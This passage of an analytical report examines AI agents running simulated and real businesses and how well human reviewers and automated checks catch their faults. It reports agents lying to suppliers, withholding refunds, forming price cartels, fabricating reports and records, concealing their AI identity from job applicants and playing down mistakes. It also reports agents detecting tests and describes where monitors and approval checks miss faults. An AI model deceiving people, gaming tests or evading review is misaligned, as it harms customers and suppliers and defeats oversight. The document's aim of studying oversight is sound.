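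### What a reviewer sees in the results

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol end the year about $1,100 apart on average, roughly the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Astra alone. If the machine's owner saw only the final balances, they could not tell which of the two models had lied.

An agent's failure to pay refunds is just as hard to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded customers about $109 per Arena game, and Opus 5 about $1.42. The difference is around 1.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's final balance, far less than an agent's earnings vary from run to run. A low refund total could also mean the products were good. The owner would have to compare the refunds with the complaints in the agent's inbox to learn that it was ignoring customers.

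An invented quote is harder to find, because each document looks normal by itself. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid a supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from the first supplier and failed to get. The second supplier matched the false price. The accounts show a successful negotiation, the email looks like ordinary bargaining, and the invoice is correct. Only someone who reads both the email and the invoice will notice the lie. If a reviewer draws 5% of the messages at random, the chance of drawing both is about 0.25%.

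The agent's reasoning does not always reveal the lie either. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 reasoned about benchmark values and possible counter-offers, as any buyer might. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79. The lie appeared in the email, which presented the results as the prices a previous distributor had charged "for months". The agent had used that distributor for about three weeks and had paid higher prices.

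Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This separates lies from memory errors, which are common. Applying it requires a full record of the model's context at each step. A business that keeps only sent emails and invoices could discover that a quote was false, but often couldn't tell whether the agent had lied or made a mistake.

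Some misconduct is easier to find because the agents wrote it down. Opus 4.6 praised itself in its annual review for avoiding refunds, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent rereads such notes and acts on them repeatedly, so one page of notes may reveal more than hundreds of messages drawn at random. Reading the notes would not catch a lie that the agent told once and never recorded there, such as the $1.00 soda price.

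Agents that form a cartel, by contrast, leave invitations and replies in their emails, which a program could search for words about prices and competitors. The search would miss an agent that followed a competitor's prices without emailing them, and it would flag many harmless emails. Still, a person would have to read far fewer messages to find an agreement this way than by random sampling.

### Other tests in which a target competes with a rule

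Vending-Bench covers one kind of business, and its agents mostly have to work out for themselves which conduct is unacceptable. Other experiments give agents a performance target that conflicts with a limit they know about.

In the 2023 insider-trading experiment mentioned earlier, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, placed GPT-4 in a struggling firm whose manager wanted better results. It then gave the agent a tip about a merger and reminded it that the company did not approve of insider trading. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its behaviour is weak evidence about current agents, but later tests kept the same design, giving the agent a target, a rule and a chance to break the rule unnoticed.

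ODCV-Bench, which Li and colleagues released in December 2025, extends this design to 40 workplace scenarios. Each gives the agent a multi-step task and a performance indicator to meet. One version of each scenario directly commands the result, while the other only puts the agent under pressure to meet the indicator. Comparing the two helps distinguish agents that break rules because they were told to from agents that choose to break them to hit a target.

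The twelve models broke constraints in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, with nine of them between 30% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models in the test, had the highest. When Li and colleagues asked the models separately to judge what they had done, the models often recognised it as unethical. Fable 5's reasoning about cartels also shows that a model can know a rule and still break it. All twelve models are now old, so the rates are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how often the agents that firms use today would break constraints.

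A newer result shows that one of these behaviours can change quickly. An OpenAI test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after a real incident and ran it on its own models, so it shows improvement on a known problem rather than on rule-breaking in general.

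GPT-6 Astra's honest record in Vending-Bench is further evidence of this. But GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation, lied to its suppliers. A firm that switches from Astra to Sol to save money can't assume that Sol will be as honest. Firms may be tempted to switch, since a simulated year cost Andon Labs $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol.

Agents have also misbehaved in tests that don't involve shops. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that assisted fraud and sabotaged code while working as autonomous agents. These case studies show that such behaviour is possible outside a profit-making game, but they can't establish how often it would occur in a firm.

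### Did the models cheat because they knew it was a simulation?

There is good evidence that the agents often knew they were in a simulation and that no one would get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Opus 4.8 discussed what "the sim" allowed. A model that lies to an imaginary wholesaler might not lie to a real one, just as a person who bluffs at poker is not necessarily dishonest at work.

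Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that models differ from people playing a game because it is less clear that models can reliably tell simulation from reality, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. An agent learns about the world mostly through text, and a real supplier's email can look exactly like a simulated one. An agent that mistakes a real business for a test could harm customers while believing that nobody can be harmed.

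The poker comparison is also weaker than it looks, because poker players have agreed to a game in which everyone may bluff, while the suppliers and customers in Vending-Bench behave like people who expect honest answers. People in real companies use phrases like "whatever it takes" without meaning that staff may break the law, even though the words could suggest that deception is acceptable. A business agent has to interpret such an instruction as a manager would.

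Awareness of the simulation also does not explain everything the models did. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although fraud would have been as harmless in a simulation as price-fixing. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one test, but suggests that the model may have avoided the misconduct that is easiest to detect. If so, the agent is least restrained where reviewers have the most difficulty detecting misconduct. Another possible explanation is that the model's training covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

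Simulation awareness can also make a model look better than it is. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it, so it might collude more in a market where it expects no punishment. Similarly, Opus 5.5 may have rejected cartels because it is more law-abiding, or because it recognised a test of collusion.

The problem grows as models learn about the tests. Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price sensitivity. It suspected that a supplier going out of business was a trap and that a customer's complaint was a test. Much of this was correct, since Andon Labs' public description of the test mentions both dishonest suppliers and refund requests. But an agent that keeps looking for signs of a test is no longer showing how it would run a real shop. Its 12th place may reflect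 its caution during tests more than its business ability.

Results from these simulations are evidence of what agents can do when they have a narrow target and little supervision, but they don't show how often agents would do the same for a real employer. Experiments with real shops, such as Anthropic's Project Vend, reduce this uncertainty because they involve real customers who can complain.

The test also doesn't show how the same agents would behave under clear rules. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI models that manage other AIs, in which an explicit instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. Similar instructions about false quotes, price agreements and refunds might substantially change the Vending-Bench results. Fable 5 and Opus 5 had already identified price-fixing as illegal, so a deployer would still have to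 check that the agent followed the instructions.

### What a few runs can establish

Andon Labs ran most models only five or six times alone and in even fewer Arena games. Runs are expensive. A long run contains many decisions, but they depend on each other. For example, an agent that joins a cartel in March will probably still be in it in June, so a hundred emails about the cartel are evidence of only one agreement.

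Small samples make the money rankings uncertain. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by only $245, and the margin of error on Opus 5's average is $2,094, so a few more runs could easily reverse their order. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to luck.

Fable 5 formed 9 cartels in 12 runs, compared with 4 in 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still arise by chance about 10% of the time. The comparison is evidence, though not conclusive, that Fable 5 colludes more, and the five Arena games in which it started every cartel strengthen that evidence.

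The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is clearer. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, which would happen by chance about once in 200 times if the two were equally inclined to collude. But they faced different opponents. Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded, so it may have received fewer invitations than Opus 5 did. Four games is also a small sample, since a model that colludes in half of all games has about a 6% chance of colluding in none of four.

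A few runs can be enough to show that a behaviour is possible. One email with an invented price, together with the invoice that contradicts it, proves that Opus 5.5 can lie to a supplier without being told to. A firm deciding whether to let an agent negotiate needs to know that, even if it doesn't know precisely how often the agent lies. To decide how many of the agent's emails to review, it also needs to know how often, and it would have to find out by counting lies in its own agent's correspondence.

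## Real shops and companies run by AI agents

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have put AI agents in charge of real vending machines, a gift shop and a café. When these agents failed, they mostly gave money away, forgot their own decisions or reported things that had not happened, whereas the agents in Andon Labs' simulation cheated suppliers and withheld refunds.

### Project Vend

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. *Project Vend* concludes that Anthropic would not hire Claudius for the job.

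Claudius lost money in simple ways. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It lost the most on metal cubes, which employees ordered as a joke and which it sold for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to people who asked for them. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when about 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop the codes, but brought them back within days.

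Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a business that did better than in the first. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

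Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some of the generosity had therefore shifted from discounts to refunds, which are more expensive because they return the full price. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

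A checklist that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them helped more. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

The CEO agent, Cash, helped so little partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and was just as eager to please. When Claudius passed on a customer's plea, Cash was inclined to respond as Claudius would. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", which suggests that they encouraged each other's odd habits. This is an example of correlated errors in a real business. The checklist, by contrast, brought in outside facts, such as a supplier's current price, before Claudius promised the customer anything. Clothius, an agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was also more useful than the CEO. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job.

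Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from any one change, because it changed many things at once and its staff had begun to tire of haggling with Claudius. The improved shop was still easy to exploit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic gave a machine to Wall Street Journal reporters, they talked it into giving away its entire stock.

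### An onion contract and a $10 job

During the second phase, a product engineer asked Claudius to agree on a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

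Neither agent saw a problem. Another employee then told them the deal would break the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. Cash cancelled the contract and apologised for "the initial overreach".

A reviewer who checked the numbers would have found nothing wrong, since the sum was small and the price came from research on wholesalers. Claudius's checklist wouldn't have helped either, because it covered price and delivery, not legality. A lawyer could also dispute whether the contract was illegal, because the Act prohibits onion futures made on a board of trade or under its rules, and this was a private deal between a shop and one customer. Cash didn't check whether the Act applied. It accepted the contract when one employee suggested it and dropped it when another objected, so a confident but mistaken colleague could probably have talked it out of a lawful deal too.

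The second case began when an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first proposed messaging the thieves, although it had no way to identify them. It then asked the employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage of $16.50 at the time. Another employee pointed out that the offer was too low and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed down and said the job would have needed the CEO's approval anyway. That requirement was a weak safeguard because Cash, the CEO, readily approved other requests.

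In both cases, a colleague saw the conversation, knew the relevant law and spoke up. Anthropic doesn't say that the AI supervisor or any automated check noticed either problem. In an office full of curious staff, someone is likely to see such a conversation by chance, but colleagues wouldn't see the same offer if the agent sent it in a private email.

A planned control worked better in a third case. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. People copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent was completely fooled, but no order went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase and anyone can see that $5 is the wrong price for a MacBook. The same control might not have stopped the onion contract, because the shop didn't have to buy anything at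 the time of the agreement.

### When the agent writes its own records

Reviewers could see the full onion contract, but they have a harder time when an agent invents the record they rely on. In one of Andon Labs' examples, co-founder Lukas Petersson asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report on a vending machine. No such report existed. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it didn't have the file, but it gave an inspection date, said the wiring and fire suppression were in order, and linked to a made-up PDF. It also claimed to have emailed a copy.

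That agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small model even for 2025, but larger models invented things too. An agent using GPT-5 said it had a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts for a person to approve. When Andon Labs' staff questioned this, it described the tool's inputs in detail and never admitted that the tool didn't exist. In Project Vend's first phase, Claudius briefly claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. It then explained the confusion by recording in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

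Evan Ratliff, a journalist, had similar trouble at HurumoAI, a software start-up that he founded in 2025 and staffed almost entirely with AI agents. In an article for *Wired* that November, he described a phone call from the agent serving as chief technology officer, which told him that user testing had finished the previous Friday and that mobile performance was up 40%. The agent had made all of this up. Each agent kept a written memory of its conversations, so a false claim from a call could become part of the record it used later.

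Ratliff could tell that the report was false because he knew what work the company had done. An executive with dozens of such teams would have to ask to see the test results. But after Ratliff and a computer science student limited how long the agents could talk in meetings, the agents produced a working prototype of an app within a few months.

Automated monitors may not catch such inventions either. Andon Labs uses other AI models to watch its agents, but to save money, each one reads only a short stretch of messages at a time. The company says these monitors often can't verify whether an agent is telling the truth, so it also has a reasoning model search longer histories afterward.

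### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent named Luna. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the products, set the prices, arranged a security system and hired the staff.

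Luna held about 20 interviews by video call with the camera off. When one applicant remarked on this, Luna said that it was an AI and had no face. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, says that Luna withheld the fact that it was an AI from candidates when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them. Of the conduct reported from these real businesses, this is the closest to the lies in Vending-Bench, because Luna misled people in order to hire them. A reviewer who read only the job advertisement and the signed contract would not find out what Luna had told each candidate.

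Luna also made ordinary management mistakes. SFist (2026) reported that it failed to schedule anyone for opening day. ABC7's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* reports that the store went three days without staff, and that co-founder Axel Backlund then found a series of messages in which Luna played down the mistake. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that an error led Luna to try to hire someone in Afghanistan.

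More seriously, the business magazine Success reported that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it had hired. If they did similar work, the difference could be unlawful unless a legitimate factor such as experience justified it. The report appears to be the only source, and with so few employees the gap could easily reflect something other than sex. A reviewer would notice the gap only by comparing the offers.

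Citing *Time*, NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the shop's bank balance fell by $38,814 in five months, from $100,000 in March to $61,186. Rent for five months is $37,500, which explains nearly the whole loss if the shop pays its own rent. If Andon Labs pays it separately, the true loss is about twice as large. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

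### The dismissal in August 2026

On August 14, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company described the dismissal more modestly than the many headlines that said an AI had fired a person. In its post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), it called the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

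Luna had written an employee handbook six days before it hired the worker. According to TechFeed's summary, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would mean dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only 6 of the worker's 17 late arrivals. The worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late. There were other problems, including personal snacks bought on the company card. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, but the lateness continued for months.

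Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own policies and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to a dismissal only after further prompting, including being told that the worker had already received warnings. Andon Labs' staff reviewed the decision. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that a person delivered the news because Luna thought it should come in a conversation.

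Humans reviewed Luna's recommendation, but they had also helped to produce it. They raised the question, supplied the missing history and pressed Luna when it gave a milder answer. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that they would have caught a bad decision Luna reached alone. The incomplete records could also matter if a worker challenged such a dismissal, because the employer would have to explain why it had ignored most of the lateness at the time.

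Accounts also differ on which model made the decision. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Luna used when the shop opened, but Andon Labs named Claude Opus 4.8 in its announcement. The company said that most models would have done the same, and it replayed the scenario with seven of them. This supports the claim that dismissal was a predictable answer once someone had asked the question, which Luna failed to do in the shop.

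Luna was no stricter in July, when it ran on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the incident as "no issue". Petersson says that a human boss would have dismissed the first worker much sooner, and that the experiment doesn't show that AI managers are more ruthless. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity".

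Andon Labs had an automated check that compares Luna's behaviour with the company's standing instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. But Luna had written the attendance policy itself, so the check probably had nothing to compare the lateness with. A deployer that lets an agent set policies also needs to give those policies to the agent's monitors.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. An agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini, managed the business while human baristas made the coffee. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, and hired staff through LinkedIn. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent screened résumés, interviewed barista applicants by phone, and made job offers by itself.

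Mona had more trouble with purchasing. Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes Andon Labs' account of how it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they told it that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the strangest deliveries to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also reports orders of 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona lost access to earlier orders once they no longer fitted into its context. The same weakness can make an agent reorder phone chargers.

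Mona also got a permit for outdoor seating. Its application to the Swedish police included a sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. People outside the company had to check the agent's work without having agreed to take part in the experiment. A business that sends unchecked documents to an authority shifts some of the work of checking them onto the public.

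By May, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and brought in $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was for setup, so those figures alone didn't show that the café would fail. But in November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café was still struggling, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the AI matched or exceeded the café's revenue. Paying a second model to check everything Mona does would increase those losses.

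By then, Mona ran on a newer OpenAI model and had the opposite problem with stock. Over the summer it stopped ordering fresh food altogether because unsold pastries were going to waste. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says the only food left was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. At lunchtime, office workers and families asked for something to eat and left. A manager who tracked only food waste would have seen a great success, but the barista Rubel Ali saw the problem every day from the counter.

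### Medvi: AI tools in a much larger company

These businesses are tiny. People sometimes cite Medvi, a US telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs online, as an example of what AI can do at a larger scale. In April 2026, the *New York Times* reported that its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had reached $401 million in sales in 2025 with AI tools and almost no employees. Earlier in 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had sent Medvi a warning letter about false or misleading claims for its drugs.

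Gallagher directed AI tools that wrote software, produced advertising and answered customers, while outside companies supplied the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. Agents therefore did not run Medvi by themselves, and the warning letter doesn't show that an agent chose to mislead anyone. The case is more relevant to the problem of review, because two people with AI tools can publish far more marketing than they can check against drug law, whether a person or a model wrote the claims.

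### How much these experiments can show

People did a lot of the work in all of these businesses. The table leaves out the engineers who built and repaired the agents' software.

| Business | Left to the agent | Done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Stock, prices, customer service | Delivering and shelving goods, making purchases, sorting out disputes |
| Andon Market | Products, prices, hiring, schedules | Signing the lease, formally employing the staff, serving customers, reviewing and carrying out the dismissal |
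| Stockholm café | Hiring, menu, orders, permits | Making and serving coffee, pointing out bad orders, replacing the model |
| HurumoAI | Planning, programming, progress reports | Setting up the agents, assigning work, limiting meetings |

In Project Vend's first phase, Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, and the agent's emails reached no one outside the experiment. In its 2025 safety report, the company said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention". Its staff found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped. One agent offered everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $1 and promised a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000. It cancelled orders only after someone questioned the finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance.

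Outsiders cannot easily measure how much humans help the agents. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes problems such as broken tools to a human "Board". Luna was responding to a reader who had asked for logs that separate human decisions from the AI's. Luna's own description is a poor substitute for those logs, because agents often misreport their work. A useful log would also record reminders and leading questions, since the dismissal depended on them.

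There is also no comparable shop with a human manager, so the losses can't show how much worse Luna and Mona did than a person would have with the same budget and location. Many new gift shops and cafés lose money in their first year, and the founders told reporters from the start that they didn't expect Andon Market to make much money. The eggs and the empty food counter are better evidence of poor management, because they don't depend on the neighbourhood.

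Publicity also affects the results. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. The company publishes embarrassing failures, which makes its accounts more credible, but strange failures also attract attention. Correctly placed orders would not make the news, so nobody can estimate an error rate from the stories. Many of Project Vend's customers were AI company employees who enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Andon Labs accepts that such testing sacrifices some realism. Ordinary customers would probably try fewer tricks, although a larger business would attract people who try them for profit.

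The agents in the real shops were more generous than those in Vending-Bench, but this is weak evidence that an agent on a newer model, under strong pressure to make money, would treat suppliers honestly. The agents in Project Vend were older models, and colleagues pleaded with them all day. The real shops also had no AI-run competitors for the agents to fix prices with.

These businesses were also unusually easy to watch. When Andon Labs had seven vending machines, its staff could read almost every customer conversation, and a café with fewer than ten purchases a day produces little to check. Even so, an employee came late for months before anyone made Luna deal with it. A chain of a thousand such shops could not rely on a barista's complaint, or a warning from a colleague who knows about onion futures, to reach someone with the authority to act.

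## Experiments on people who review agents' actions

The example firm's reviewers are assumed to catch 60% of the faults they see. When researchers plant known faults and count how many people notice, the catch rate is usually below half. For a dangerous command among routine approval prompts, it is about one in seven.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks the user to approve commands in its older default mode, while in auto mode an automated check allows or blocks them. Anthropic wanted to know whether the check was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

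A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about their approvals. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

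The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points in either direction. If the example firm's reviewers had the testers' catch rate and looked at all 2,000 daily actions, they would stop fewer than 3 of the 20 faults, compared with 12 at the assumed rate.

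Adding a person after the check would have helped very little. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, which would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%. They also approved 800 commands that the check blocked. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Perhaps some commands seem more harmless than others, which makes them harder for both people and the check to catch.

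People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described this problem as approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, though. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late prompts may have gone disproportionately to people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts.

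### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had nothing to lose, whereas a developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work, and would know better which files matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. A developer who uses an agent every day also answers far more prompts than a tester does in one session. Anthropic says its users approve 97% of prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't show whether developers review more carefully than the testers did.

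Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment. But users had chosen their own mode, so the gap could also arise if they switched to manual approval for riskier work.

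Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It built the check to block destructive and irreversible actions, so the experiment tested the check on the kind of fault it was designed to find. The article doesn't say how often the check or the testers refused harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal, so the check doesn't block everything, but nobody has reported how many of those refusals were justified.

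Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment with the same title as Anthropic's article, accepts that the check is better than asking people to approve actions constantly. He points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. For example, a software package's instructions might tell the agent to download a helper program that steals data, and Willison doesn't see how any version of the check could prevent that. In a test of an earlier version on ambiguous tasks, the check missed 81% of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

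A dangerous command is easier to judge than many business faults because a person who knows the system can see the danger in the approval prompt. A manager reading an approval prompt for an email or an order couldn't tell that a quote was invented or a safety certificate was missing. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers catch business or legal errors.

### Reviewing code, messages and assessments

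A reviewer who spends minutes on a finished piece of work has a better chance of catching a fault than someone clicking through prompts. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that the automatic tests didn't reveal. The code had to pass those tests before participants could hand it in, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

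In one task, the program was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance wouldn't be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 23 of those 65 cases, though, the extra check was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they looked at the evidence without realising what it meant. A firm that only records whether a reviewer ran a check would therefore overestimate how well its review works.

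Reviewers' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. Among those who missed a defect, 79% rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairs, so this doesn't show that making people spend longer would double the share of defects they catch.

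The tasks were short and the stakes were low. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so the 39% average depends heavily on these particular defects, and a different set could easily have produced 20% or 60%.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-written draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

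*EduPanel* (2026) also measured false alarms, which matter a lot when faults are rare. Experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, but also objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If the example firm's reviewers performed like this on all 2,000 actions, they would flag about 207 a day, of which only about 9 would be faulty. Someone would have to sort the real faults from the false alarms, and the agents' users would soon expect objections to be mistaken. The experts also caught more of the large errors, finding 55% of ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two.

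People miss many errors in human work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which reviewers of scientific papers looked for planted mistakes. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. These rates are close to the physicians'. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from reviewing long, plausible text, whoever wrote it.

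| Reviewers | What they checked | Share of planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | Approval prompts from a coding agent | 14% |
| 522 scientific reviewers | Research papers | 29% |
| 20 physicians | AI-written replies to patients | About 33% |
| 36 programmers | Code from an agent | 39% (found and fixed) |
| Experts on teaching | AI assessments of teaching videos | 44% |

Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone reviewing such a note can compare it with what the doctor said. A manager can likewise check an agent's purchase against the delivery, but often has nothing to compare an agent's market report with. Careful review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed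 an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft.

Omissions, such as the skipped consent check mentioned earlier, are harder to find, even when reviewers have an original to check against. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can catch a made-up court case by looking it up, but would have to redo the research to discover that the AI left out a decisive one.

Even errors that are easy to check get through when nobody checks them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations, which shows that a professional duty to check, backed by court sanctions, has not been enough to stop them. The catch rate can't be calculated from this number, because nobody knows how many fabrications people removed before filing.

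### Automation bias, and how much expertise helps

People miss such errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike approval fatigue, which stops reviewers from looking properly, automation bias can affect the first decision of the day. A reviewer may look at the evidence and still accept the machine's answer over it.

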